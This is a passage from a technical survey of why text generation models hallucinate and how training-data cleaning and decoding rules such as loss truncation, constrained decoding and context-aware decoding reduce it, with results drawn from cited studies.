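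Wang (2020) estimated in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* that about 40 percent of the content of RotoWire, a set of basketball reports, has no match in the accompanying tables. In a sample of 30 reports, 44 percent of the unsupported statements concerned past games and career records, the largest group, and 21 percent concerned the team's schedule. Dhingra and colleagues found extra information in 62 percent of the references for WikiBio.

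About 40 percent of E2E examples are also noisy, but many of their references omit information rather than add it. In *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG*, Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis (2024) found that 24 of 90 studies used E2E, 15 used WikiBio and 14 used RotoWire. Much of the field's evidence therefore comes from models trained on noisy references.

### Adding noise on purpose

Similar rates in references and outputs are only a correlation. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* tests the cause directly. Its authors added about 21,000 wrong sentence pairs to 160,000 German-English training pairs, in four patterns, and trained a separate model on each mixture. They then examined the translations of 21 sentences:

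| Wrong pairs added | Hallucinations, German to English | Hallucinations, English to German | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 | Ordinary translation |
| Different sources, different targets | 7 | 3 | Fluent but unrelated text |
| Different sources, 21 repeated targets | 9 | 2 | Copy of a training target |
| 21 repeated sources, different targets | 16 | 10 | Phrases repeated over and over |
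| 21 repeated pairs | 21 | 21 | The wrong target from training |

In the last two patterns, the test sentences had appeared in training with wrong targets, but in the others they had not appeared at all. After training with repeated targets, one model translated a sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this."

The attention map for that translation had the stuck pattern that researchers associate with hallucinations. In this case the noise in the training data came first, which suggests the attention pattern was a symptom.

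The usual test, BLEU on ordinary German-English sentences, would hardly have revealed the damage. The score was 33.7 without noise and between 33.3 and 34.0 with it. The experiment is small, though, and the two sentences in each wrong pair were unrelated, so it doesn't show what happens when a mostly correct reference adds one fact.

Noise can also spread when models generate training data for other models. The same researchers used their models to retranslate the original training set, as in distillation, and automatically counted likely hallucinations. They found 41 in the original translations, 120 in those from the noise-free model, and 688 in those from the model trained with repeated targets.

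Another of their experiments concerned memorization. They trained ten models on random subsets of the original data and gave each training pair a memorization value:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \mathbb{E}[M \mid i \text{ in training}] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

M measures how closely a model's translation of sentence i matches the reference. A high memorization score means that models translate the sentence well only if they were trained on it. The researchers took the 100 most memorized sentences and 100 random others, and put a common word in front of each. When M measured overlap of character sequences, this caused hallucinations in 51 of the memorized sentences and 1 of the others. The difference was smaller with other choices of M, at 42 to 2 with BLEU and 8 to 4 when M required an exact match.

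The paper's examples of memorized sentences are correct but unusual, such as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble" for "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", so memorized sentences aren't necessarily noisy. The result is therefore better evidence about rare sentences than about bad references.

### Loss truncation

If bad references cause hallucinations, removing them should help. One way to find them is by their training loss. In Gigaword, Kang and Hashimoto found an average loss of 34.3 for headlines with new facts and 20.5 for the rest. Their method, loss truncation, first trains the model on all the data, then continues while skipping the examples with the highest losses:

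$$L = \text{NLL}\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{NLL} < \text{cutoff}]$$

NLL is −log p for the whole reference, and the program updates the cutoff from the losses of the last 10,000 examples.

The justification rests on a different goal, which is to make the model's text hard to distinguish from human text. In the treatment example, a model that never adds a duration has an infinite log loss, but the best possible classifier would identify its text correctly only 65 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Kang and Hashimoto prove that

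$$TV^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,KL(p_t\,\|\,p) + 2c + c^2$$

TV is the total variation distance between model and human text, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). The share of dropped references is c, and the KL term is the model's excess log loss on the remaining references, whose distribution is p_t. The bound is informative only if c is below about 0.41, since otherwise the right side exceeds 1. On Gigaword they set c to 0.6, so only the experimental results support the method there.

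Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. The system with loss truncation scored 3.79, the human headlines 3.63 and beam search from an ordinary model 3.51. But the system with loss truncation also generated many headlines for each article and picked from the most probable tenth, which reduced its diversity score from 0.88 to 0.12. Kang and Hashimoto don't report a factuality rating for truncation alone, so how much it contributed to the 3.79 is unknown.

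Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, compared it with simpler filters on five datasets. Cochrane pairs medical abstracts with expert summaries, while MedEasi and ASSET pair sentences with simplified versions. They counted an output as hallucinated if it contained a name, number, date or, in the medical sets, a condition that was missing from the source:

| Dataset | No filtering | Loss truncation | Truncation by entity loss | Dropping sentences | Dropping examples |
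|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 69.3% | 42.7% | 20.6% | 42.1% | 37.1% |
| MedEasi | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| ASSET | 17.0% | 14.2% | 6.9% | 12.8% | 22.3% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 68.1% | 58.8% | 61.3% | 32.0% | 66.7% |
| XSum | 76.9% | 72.6% | 75.5% | 70.0% | 69.3% |

Loss truncation always helped, but often only slightly, because the losses of noisy and clean references overlap. On XSum, after one pass through the training data, noisy references had an average loss of 0.049 and clean ones 0.043. Flores and Cohan therefore tried setting the cutoff by the loss on names, numbers and similar entities alone, which worked well on Cochrane and ASSET. On XSum, however, unsupported entities had a lower average loss than supported ones (0.95 against 1.35), so this cutoff would tend to remove the wrong examples. A model can learn to predict a common addition, which then has a low loss.

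### What filtering costs

The last two columns of the table come from filters that detect unsupported entities directly and remove either the sentence containing them or the whole example. On XSum, removing whole examples cut the training set by 46 percent but lowered the hallucination rate by less than 8 points. One likely reason is that Flores and Cohan started from a BART model that had already been fine-tuned on the full XSum. On Cochrane, the same filter left only 245 of 3,568 examples, and ROUGE-L fell from 44.7 to 31.9.

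Filtering can also make the output less informative. In *Controlled Hallucinations*, Filippova (2020) trained a model on the cleanest fifth of WikiBio. PARENT precision rose only from 75.9 to 76.3, while recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7.

In *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021), Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues instead cut the unsupported words out of the references. The hallucination rate dropped from 4.20 to 0.74 percent, but the average description shrank from 13.8 to 12.0 words. One table gave a man's date of birth and described him as a professor, historian and encyclopedist. The model wrote only "wayne r. dynes is a professor."

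The drawback was smaller on RotoWire. Wang removed passages that the tables didn't support, then retrained existing models on the shorter reports. The share of records in the generated text that matched the table rose by 2.7 percentage points on average, and coverage of the relevant records changed little for most models. The 2.7-point rise probably understates the improvement, because the measure ignores claims that don't correspond to any type of record, such as an invented winning streak.

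### Correcting the inputs

Another option is to keep the reference and change the source to match it. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, did this for E2E with a script that reads the restaurant's attributes from each description. The share of attributes that the model added, missed or got wrong fell from 15.94 to 0.97 percent. When the model also reranked its outputs, the share fell from 4.27 to 0.12 percent.

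That figure mostly measures omissions, not hallucination. The first model missed 15.77 percent of attributes and added only 0.06 percent. After full cleaning, the rate of additions rose slightly, to 0.20 percent. When Dušek and colleagues corrected only the examples with added facts, the total error rate was still 13.09 percent. Correcting only those with missing facts reduced it to 2.61 percent.

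### Labeling the noise instead of removing it

Filtering throws away the good parts of noisy examples. Fillippova kept all the data and told the model how noisy each example was. The method compares the generator with a language model that has the same design but no source, much as Miao and colleagues did in translation. The noise score of a reference is

$$hal = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \mathbb{1}\left[\hat y_t \ne y_t \;\text{ and }\; p_{LM}(y_t) > p(y_t)\right]$$

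Here ŷ_t is the word the generator predicts and |y| is the length of the reference. A word counts as noise if the generator fails to predict it and the source-free model gives it a higher probability than the generator does. For example, if the table gives a person's profession but not their nationality, the generator predicts "writer" after "is a" and gives "french" a low probability.

The program sorts references into five groups by score and puts the group's tag in front of each source. During generation, it always uses the tag for the least noisy group. In a human evaluation of 200 tables, this raised the share of faithful descriptions from 51 to 66 percent, while the number of table cells covered stayed at 4.5. With a simpler score, the share of reference words missing from the table, 76 percent of descriptions were faithful, but they covered 4.3 cells. With Tian and colleagues' confident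 decoding, 68 percent were faithful and they covered 4.1 cells.

A single tag doesn't show the model which words are unsupported. Rebuffel and colleagues therefore labeled each word. They scored words on whether they appear in the table or often occur with the table's entries elsewhere in the dataset, then averaged the scores within each statement so that all its words got the same label. The labels agreed with human judgments 87.5 percent of the time but identified only 60 percent of the words that people had marked as unsupported.

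Their decoder has three parallel branches, for content, hallucination and fluency. When the source supports a reference word, training uses the content and fluency branches with equal weight. When it doesn't, the hallucination branch replaces the content branch. This lets the model learn from the whole sentence while keeping most of the unsupported material in one branch. During generation, the weights are 0.4 for content, 0.1 for hallucination and 0.5 for fluency.

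This reduced the automatic hallucination rate from 4.20 to 1.43 percent, and the descriptions became slightly longer. Annotators also judged 300 tables:

| Descriptions | Fluent | Factual | Cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 98.7% | 32.0% | 4.47 |
| Model with the highest BLEU score | 97.4% | 55.0% | 4.45 |
| Trained on filtered words | 93.5% | 86.1% | 4.07 |
| Trained with word labels | 99.6% | 76.6% | 4.46 |

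Filtering improved factuality the most, while word labels improved it less but gave better coverage and fluency. Even the model that used no such method was factual more often than the references it learned from. Decoding that favors the most probable words can leave out additions that vary from one reference to the next, as in the treatment example.

Rebuffel and colleagues also trained models on ToTTo's unedited Wikipedia sentences. Word labels raised the share of fully factual outputs from 20.6 to 55.9 percent, and filtering raised it to 50.0 percent. Only 8.8 percent of the filtered model's outputs were fully fluent, because most of its training sentences were fragments.

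### Hallucination on clean data

If noise in the references were the whole cause, a model trained on clean references should be about as faithful as those references. *ToTTo* (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset designed to have clean references. Annotators took sentences from Wikipedia, highlighted the table cells that supported them and deleted the unsupported phrases. The deletions cut the average sentence length from 26.6 to 15.9 tokens.

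Raters found 93.6 percent of the finished references faithful, but only 76.2 percent of the best model's sentences. The model was unfaithful nearly four times as often as its references. The raters accepted facts that appeared only in another reference, so the true rates of faithfulness may be lower. The references still contain some noise, since 12 of 100 sampled needed background knowledge, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

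Some of the remaining errors come from the inputs. Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2024), in *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems*, examined ToTTo's tables on politics. In one, the highlighted cells named the winner but gave only the loser's share of the vote, 7.54 percent. Llama 2 13B's output gave the winner that share and the loser a made-up 22.38 percent. After the researchers added the missing cells, both results were correct. Similar corrections to 210 tables reduced the factual errors of two fine-tuned T5 models by 57 and 62 percent.

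### Large models and prompting

Pretraining alone doesn't protect a model from noisy references. Flores and Cohan's BART model learned from Cochrane to write that the evidence was current to a certain date, and it filled in wrong dates. But BART is small by current standards, so it is unclear how much noisy references would harm a much larger model.

Prompting a model without fine-tuning avoids the task's references. This can work very well on simple inputs, as it did for the large models Kochelka and colleagues tested. But prompted models have still learned from ordinary text, where writers often add background.

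Sundararajan and colleagues prompted Llama 2 without examples, and it still added facts. One table listed the candidates for two US Senate seats, with several names, parties and vote shares packed into each cell. The 7-billion-parameter version left these out and described how the Republicans had won control of the chamber. When the researchers put each value in its own cell, the model reported both results correctly. On 40 difficult tables, corrections of this kind reduced factual errors by 52 percent for that model and 76 percent for the 13-billion-parameter version, with no change to the models or their training data.

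## Decoding rules that block or discount unsupported words

Cleaner references and corrected inputs change the data, but someone who has only a finished model can instead change its decoding rule without altering the weights. Decoding rules normally don't check anything against the source. Some proposed rules forbid or require particular words. Others keep every word available but lower the scores of words that the model would have favored without the source.

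An instruction in the prompt often isn't enough, though it is simpler than a decoding rule. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of claims and asked for a text that included all of them and nothing else. No model, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, managed this in more than 30 percent of cases. Failures included omissions as well as additions, and the lists were long, averaging about 12 to 50 claims depending on the task.

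### Checking the output against a tree

Balakrishnan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Decoding for Neural NLG from Compositional Representations in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, built such a check into a generator of restaurant descriptions and weather reports. The generator's input is a tree whose branches show how to group the facts, for example which two to contrast with "but". As it writes, the generator also produces labeled brackets that mark which part of the tree each phrase expresses.

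During beam search, a program compares these brackets with the input. It accepts an opening bracket only if that item belongs to the current branch and hasn't appeared there yet. It accepts a closing bracket, or the end of the text, only when every item in the branch has appeared. Suppose the tree contains a statement of the restaurant's name, then a contrast between its high prices and its high customer rating:

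1. The model opens the statement and writes the name and "is".
2. Its most probable next step is to open a bracket for the rating, which would lead to "is highly rated and expensive". The rating belongs to the contrast, so the program removes this option.
3. The model closes the statement instead. The program accepts this because the name was the only item in it.
4. The model opens the contrast and writes "expensive" in the bracket for the price. The program would now reject an attempt to close the contrast, because the rating is still missing.
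5. The model adds "but highly rated", closes the contrast and ends the text.

A bracket for a fact outside the tree, such as the type of food, would fail at every step.

Annotators judged whether the outputs were correct, counting missing facts and wrong structure as errors along with hallucinations. The harder cases were E2E descriptions with a contrast, and weather reports with a contrast, a justification or an unfamiliar combination of facts:

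| Model | E2E | Harder E2E cases | Weather | Harder weather cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list of facts | 63.9% | 30.9% | 77.1% | 79.0% |
| Tree, no constraints | 83.9% | 54.4% | 87.6% | 86.0% |
| Tree with constraints | 85.9% | 66.1% | 91.8% | 93.4% |

On the full test sets, most of the improvement came from the tree itself, which also gives the model information about how the reference is organized. The constraints mattered more in the harder cases. For about 1.5 percent of the weather inputs, the constrained search found no valid output, often because the model kept repeating a word. Balakrishnan and colleagues left these inputs out of the results.

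The program checks only the brackets, so the model can get around the constraints by mentioning an extra fact without opening a bracket for it, which it sometimes did on unusual inputs. The model can also put the wrong words inside a correct bracket. The method needs training texts that already contain brackets, which annotators had to add to more than 33,000 weather reports.

### Requiring words from the article

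In *Constrained Abstractive Summarization*, Mao, Ren and colleagues (2020) worked with news articles, which don't come with a tree of permitted facts. They chose up to three important phrases from the article that the model's ordinary summary had left out, and forced the model to include them. The search divides its beam among partial summaries that contain different numbers of the required phrases, and doesn't let a summary end until it contains all of them.

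In one example, the ordinary summary said that the singer Tom Jones would return to "the bbc 's voice uk", but the program was moving to another channel, ITV. With "ITV" as a required word, the model wrote that he would return to "itv 's the voice uk next year". The required name replaced the wrong one, even though no rule blocked "BBC".

Three annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries. The constrained summary was more consistent with the article in 34 percent of pairs, less consistent in 14 percent and about the same in the rest. The method also raised ROUGE scores slightly. With a beam of 10, summarizing the XSum test set took 68 minutes instead of 44, and with a beam of 50 it took 10 hours instead of 2.5.

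Mao and colleagues also simulated a human editor by requiring words from the reference summary. Requiring a single four-word phrase raised ROUGE-2 on XSum from 16.5 to as much as 30.3. This gain is little evidence of faithfulness, since the output is bound to share those words with the reference. On average, the references also contained 4.0 tokens of names per article that the ordinary summaries lacked, but only 0.8 of these tokens occurred in the article, so making a summary match its reference would often mean adding hallucinated names.

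### Backing out of unsupported continuations

Requiring supported words doesn't stop the model from adding unsupported ones. King, Shen and colleagues (2022) tried to block these directly in *Don't Say What You Don't Know*, and began by examining why a summarizer adds them. Among 43 XSum references about football signings, 88 percent gave the player's position, whether or not the article did. Leaving the position out therefore has a probability of about 12 percent. If any one position is more probable than that, the model will name it, even if it is more likely to be wrong than right. In one case BART called a striker a "midfielder" and also got his first name and the terms of the deal wrong.

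Their method, PINOCCHIO, runs up to eight simple checks on each candidate word during beam search. A word passes if it meets any one of them. The checks are of three kinds:

- The model is confident about the next word.
- The model is attending to source text that resembles the word.
- The word is very common, like "the" or "of", and so unlikely to be a hallucination.

If every leading candidate fails, the program deletes the last word of each partial summary, marks those paths as closed and searches again. After too many such steps, it stops without producing a summary.

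Annotators rated consistency with the source from 1 to 5 on XSum and on SCD, a new dataset of descriptions of scientific concepts drawn from research papers:

| | Summaries produced | Fully consistent | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, BART | 282 | 28.7% | 4.79 |
| XSum, PINOCCHIO | 211 | 42.2% | 4.65 |
| SCD, BART | 268 | 20.9% | 4.54 |
| SCD, PINOCCHIO | 207 | 39.6% | 4.34 |

On XSum, the number of fully consistent summaries rose only from about 81 to 89, while the number with some inconsistency fell from about 201 to 122. Much of the improvement therefore came from producing no summary for some inputs. When the method did produce a summary, annotators rated it more consistent than BART's in 24 percent of XSum cases and less consistent in 13 percent. On SCD, the number of good texts rose more, from about 56 to 82.

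In the full test sets, the method produced no output for 26 percent of XSum articles and 60 percent of SCD concepts, but for only 0.4 percent of CNN/DailyMail articles, whose summaries mostly copy from the source. King and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting about 20 examples from each dataset. In preliminary tests, the settings that worked for BART didn't work for PEGASUS, another summarizer.

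### The right words in the wrong relation

All these constraints apply to words or labels, but a hallucination is often a false relation between supported words. The sentence "A man of 45 with a cough got pneumonia from antibiotics" includes facts from the patient table and no name from outside it, so a rule that checks names would accept it. Such a rule would also accept the election report in which Llama 2 gave the winner the loser's share of the vote.

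In a borderline example from Mao and colleagues, the article was about possible sites for a British spaceport. The ordinary summary said that "a council" had backed the plans. When "Gwynedd" was a required word, the model wrote "gwynedd council". The reference summary says only that a site in Gwynedd was under consideration. The required word made the statement more specific, but the constraint can't establish whether that council had backed the plans.

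King and colleagues found similar errors when they examined 20 of PINOCCHIO's inconsistent descriptions. About a fifth changed the source's meaning in paraphrase. One, for example, described something with "a long history of being used" for a purpose as "the model of choice" for it. Another fifth treated two different things as the same.

### Subtracting the source-free prediction

A hard constraint also needs a reliable way to decide which words the source supports. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, avoid that decision by running the model twice at each step, with and without the source. Their method, context-aware decoding, draws the next word from

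$$\text{softmax}\left[(1+a)\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid \text{prefix}, x) - a\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid \text{prefix})\right]$$

The logits are the model's scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Both runs include the instruction, such as "Summarize the article in one sentence", but only one includes the article. The number a sets the strength of the correction, and a = 0 is ordinary decoding. The same rule in terms of probabilities is

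$$p_{new}(y_t) \;\propto\; p(y_t \mid \text{prefix}, x)\left(\frac{p(y_t \mid \text{prefix}, x)}{p(y_t \mid \text{prefix})}\right)^{a}$$

In the earlier two-word example, the source raises the probability of the supported word A from 0.05 to 0.45 and lowers that of the habitual word B from 0.95 to 0.55, so B is still more likely. With a = 0.5, A scores 0.45 × √(0.45/0.05) = 1.35 and B scores 0.55 × √(0.55/0.95) = 0.42. After rescaling the scores to sum to 1, A has a probability of 0.76. With a = 1, that probability is 0.93.

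Bayes' rule explains the reversal. The habit favored B by 19 to 1, while the evidence favored A by only about 15.5 to 1. Context-aware decoding raises the evidence ratio to the power 1 + a and leaves the habit unchanged. With a = 0.5, the evidence favors A by about 61 to 1, which outweighs the habit. Miao and colleagues' training method compares the same two predictions but needs a separate language model and new training.

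Shi and colleagues used a = 0.5 for summaries and a = 1 for questions where the passage contradicts what the model knows. They scored summaries with FactKB, a classifier that estimates whether a summary is faithful to its article. The questions came from Longpre and colleagues' set, in which another name replaces the answer in the passage. Each cell gives the score with ordinary decoding, then with context-aware decoding:

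| Model | CNN/DailyMail, FactKB | XSum, FactKB | Altered passages, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 81.7 → 87.0 | 38.2 → 45.6 | 14.7% → 29.0% |
| LLaMA 30B | 76.8 → 87.8 | 47.7 → 66.4 | 9.6% → 37.7% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 90.4 → 93.1 | 29.8 → 35.0 | 73.0% → 77.1% |

FLAN-T5, the only one of the three trained to follow instructions, already relied on the passage most of the time and gained less there. For OPT, the gain on altered passages grew with model size, which fits the finding that larger models give memorized answers more often.

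Xu (2023), in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, repeated the news experiments with eight models of 3 to 11 billion parameters. He added two datasets in which the summary has to answer a question, one drawn from debates and one, PubMedQA, from medical research. The table gives averages over the eight models, with FactKB before ROUGE-L:

| Dataset | a = 0 | a = 0.15 | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 |
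|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 85.2 / 25.8 | 87.2 / 27.1 | 88.4 / 27.4 | 87.7 / 27.3 |
| XSum | 50.1 / 19.7 | 55.7 / 19.8 | 58.0 / 19.9 | 58.1 / 19.4 |
| Debates | 32.7 / 13.8 | 35.1 / 13.3 | 38.1 / 13.1 | 38.7 / 13.0 |
| PubMedQA | 89.1 / 24.0 | 90.6 / 23.8 | 91.7 / 23.4 | 93.3 / 23.1 |

The average FactKB score rose on every dataset, although both sizes of FLAN-T5 scored slightly lower on CNN/DailyMail and PubMedQA with a = 0.3. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Xu had people check the summaries, so the results for summaries depend on how well FactKB recognizes hallucinations.

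### What the subtraction costs

On CNN/DailyMail, Xu found that the extra run raised the time per token from 0.042 to 0.077 seconds. Computation grows much less, because the extra run doesn't have to read the article. By his formula, a 60-token summary of a 1,000-token article with a 10-token instruction needs about 7 percent more computation. But the two runs happen one after the other at every token, and running them in parallel takes more memory.

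The subtraction also penalizes words to which the source-free model correctly assigns high probability, so subtracting too much can make the output ungrammatical. Suppose a description of the patient has reached "was diagnosed". The next word should be "with", which has a probability of 0.90 with the table and 0.98 without it. "Pneumonia" has a probability of 0.02 with the table and 0.0001 without it. If we consider only these two words, context-aware decoding gives "pneumonia" a probability of 0.25 with a = 0.5 and 0.83 with a = 1, so the higher setting would probably produce "was diagnosed pneumonia".

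One remedy is a plausibility cut-off, which excludes any word whose ordinary probability is less than, say, a tenth of the most likely word's. In this example, "pneumonia" would have needed a probability of at least 0.09 to remain a candidate.

Context-aware decoding can also lower accuracy when the passage has not been altered. In that case, FLAN-T5 11B answered 82.5 percent of questions correctly with the method and 85.5 percent without it. Shi and colleagues point out that the model had been trained on these questions.

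A translation experiment shows the same trade-off. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, compare the real source x with a random other sentence x′ instead of with no source at all. Each word scores

$$\log\left(p(y_t \mid \text{prefix}, x) - \lambda\, p(y_t \mid \text{prefix}, x')\right)$$

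A translation unrelated to its source should be about as probable given one source sentence as another, so the subtraction removes most of its score. In tests of the model M2M-100 on 57 language pairs, using λ = 0.7 reduced the share of very poor translations, a rough proxy for hallucinations, from 7.3 to 2.4 percent. The share fell most among languages with little training data, such as Pashto and Zulu, from 13.0 to 4.1 percent. Translation between English and German or French had almost no such failures to begin with, and its quality score, chrF2, dropped from 61.3 to 60.8.

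Sennrich and colleagues also found that the number of translations that came out in English by mistake rose from 260 to 375 out of 57,684. A second penalty, which compares the requested target language with English and with the source language, reduced that number to 88.

### Switching the penalty on when the model is uncertain

If the penalty does harm on words that need no correction, it makes sense to apply it only where a hallucination is likely. Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, looked for such places in the 500 XSum references that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. They measured the model's uncertainty about each next word by its entropy:

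$$H_t = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid \text{prefix}, x)\,\log p(y \mid \text{prefix}, x)$$

Entropy is zero if one word has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more words. The experiments tested BART and a smaller Transformer without pretraining. For one model, entropy averaged 3.1 at the first word of an unsupported passage and 2.4 at supported words. For the other, the averages were about 4.2 and 3.8. Later words in an unsupported passage had about the same entropy as supported words.

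So a model tends to be uncertain when it begins a hallucination and then to continue it with normal confidence. PINOCCHIO's confidence check would therefore let many of the later words through. The pattern also fits the evidence on exposure bias.

Their decoding rule subtracts a language model's prediction only when entropy reaches a threshold τ:

$$\text{score}(y_t) = \log p(y_t \mid \text{prefix}, x) - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[H_t \ge \tau]\,\log p_{LM}(y_t \mid \text{prefix})$$

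With λ = 1, the score above the threshold is the pointwise mutual information between the word and the source, which measures how much more probable the source makes the word. The language model is separate and was trained on XSum articles and summaries.

The threshold was about 3.6 for both models. In the two-word example, the entropy is 0.69, which is near the maximum for two words but far below the threshold, so the rule would stay off and the model would choose B. If the rule were on, even the small weight used for the Transformer, λ = 0.13, would give A a score of 0.67 and B a score of 0.55, so the model would choose A. An entropy threshold turns the rule on when the model has many options and no clear favorite, but not when a strong habit competes with one supported word.

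The effect on whole summaries was small and inconsistent. FACTScore and FactCC are both automatic measures of faithfulness:

| | ROUGE-L | FACTScore | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, beam search | 0.252 | 0.155 | 0.221 |
| Transformer, with the rule | 0.249 | 0.167 | 0.193 |
| BART, beam search | 0.372 | 0.126 | 0.232 |
| BART, with the rule | 0.372 | 0.128 | 0.227 |

Van der Poel and colleagues give more weight to FACTScore because its classifier was trained on XSum, while FactCC's was trained on CNN/DailyMail. But they had no human ratings to check that choice against.

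They also scored the annotated references under the new rule. For BART, the log-probability fell by an average of 0.13 for the first word of an unsupported passage and 0.07 for a supported word. The rule was meant to produce a larger drop for unsupported passages, but they had chosen λ and τ partly to lower the scores of such first words in the same 500 references.

The example outputs show how uneven the effect was. For an article about a drunk driver who had killed a police support officer on a motorbike, BART with the rule added that the driver had been drinking, which the article supports. The Transformer's ordinary summary correctly mentioned a man's death, but with the rule it wrote that the crash had "killed a couple".

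### A critic for each next word

The methods that subtract a prediction treat a word as suspect if it is likely without the source. Critic-driven decoding instead trains a classifier to judge whether the text so far, including the candidate word, matches the data. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, derive the rule from Bayes' theorem. If c means "the text matches the data", then

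$$p(y_t \mid \text{prefix}, x, c) \;\propto\; p(c \mid \text{prefix}, y_t, x)\; p(y_t \mid \text{prefix}, x)$$

In practice, the decoder raises the critic's probability to a power λ, which was 0.25 for WebNLG, and multiplies the result by the generator's probability for the word. Suppose the generator gives A a probability of 0.45 and B 0.55, while the critic gives A a 0.9 chance of matching the table and B a 0.2 chance. Then A scores 0.45 × 0.9^0.25 = 0.44 and B scores 0.55 × 0.2^0.25 = 0.37, so A ranks higher. A function word like "with" isn't penalized as long as the critic recognizes it as harmless.

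The critic runs only on the generator's five most probable words at each step. The critic is unreliable when given only a word or two, so its weight rises gradually over the first five tokens.

Training the critic requires no new annotation. Every beginning of a reference serves as a positive example. The simplest version creates negative examples by replacing the last word with a random one from another reference. Other versions replace a correct sentence with a wrong one, or use a language model to suggest the wrong word.

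On WebNLG, with a BART generator, five annotators judged outputs for 100 inputs. A major hallucination is an unsupported fact, while minor ones are mostly misspelled names. The last column gives the average entailment score on the whole test set:

| Decoding | Major hallucinations | Minor hallucinations | Omissions | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 40% | 22% | 25% | 0.841 |
| Critic trained on random words | 30% | 21% | 20% | 0.855 |
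| Critic trained on wrong words and sentences | 29% | 21% | 27% | 0.868 |
| Critic trained on a source-free model's words | 29% | 18% | 23% | 0.859 |
| Critic trained on the generator's own words | 37% | 22% | 26% | 0.834 |

Ten fewer hallucinated outputs in 100 is modest evidence, but the automatic scores also show an improvement for the three better critics. With beam search, the critics also raised the entailment score, from 0.852 to as much as 0.898. For inputs of five or more facts, the critic trained on random words lowered the rate of major hallucinations by 20 percentage points.

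The critic trained on the generator's own mistakes helped least, probably because many of the outputs labeled as mistakes were correct. In one of Lango and Dušek's examples, the data gives a ship's length and type of engine. The reference mentions the engine first, so the method labels "The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m" as a negative example, although the length is right. The critic then learns to reject faithful text that differs from the reference.

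The choice of critic didn't transfer well to OpenDialKG, a set of dialogue turns paired with facts. With λ set to 1, the critic trained on random words raised the entailment score from 0.748 to 0.796 but lowered BLEU from 11.7 to 9.7, while the one trained on a source-free model's words lowered the entailment score to 0.713. All versions slow down generation, and none can supply a supported word that is missing from the generator's top candidates. They also score a sentence before it is complete, unlike the lookahead methods used in reranking.

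### Where the gains in image captioning came from

Contrastive decoding, the general name for rules that subtract a less reliable prediction, is also popular for models that describe images. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) re-examined three such methods in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. All three use the formula of context-aware decoding, but the prediction they subtract comes from a run with a worse input instead of a run without the source. Visual contrastive decoding degrades the image with random noise, instruction contrastive decoding puts a misleading instruction in the prompt, and self-introspective decoding keeps only the least informative parts of the image. The methods also apply a plausibility cut-off, usually a tenth of the leading word's probability.

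To separate the effects, the researchers tried the cut-off without any subtraction. They also tried greedy decoding, which uses neither. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention an object missing from the image, for 500 images:

| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
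| Self-introspective decoding | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the cut-off only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best for every model. Bendre and colleagues attribute the reported gains to the cut-off, which removes unlikely words and so makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding. When they replaced the subtraction in visual contrastive decoding with random noise of the same average size and spread, LLaVA invented objects in 51.4 percent of captions, compared with 57.2 percent with the subtraction.

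Researchers who tested visual contrastive decoding on LLaVA found little sign that subtracting the model's scores for a degraded image targets hallucinations. When LLaVA wrongly answered "yes" to a question about whether an object was in the picture, the method pushed the answer further toward "yes" in 96.5 percent of cases. It pushed correct "yes" answers almost as hard. They think the model can still tell from the degraded image whether the object is there, so that information is present in both runs and the subtraction largely cancels it.

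This explanation applies less well to context-aware decoding, where the second run has no source to get the information from. But the comparison with greedy decoding matters for Shi and colleagues' summaries, because their baseline used sampling. When the source-free run has no preference among the candidate words, their formula with a = 0.5 raises each probability to the power 1.5. This is the same as lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.67, which makes the output less random. Some of the improvement in FactKB could come from the reduced randomness alone.

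The results on altered passages are stronger evidence for the subtraction. Shi and colleagues used greedy decoding in those tests both with and without their method, and sharpening a distribution doesn't change which word is most probable. LLaMA 30B's rise from 9.6 to 37.7 percent must therefore come from discounting what the model would have answered without the passage.

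## Reranking candidates by faithfulness

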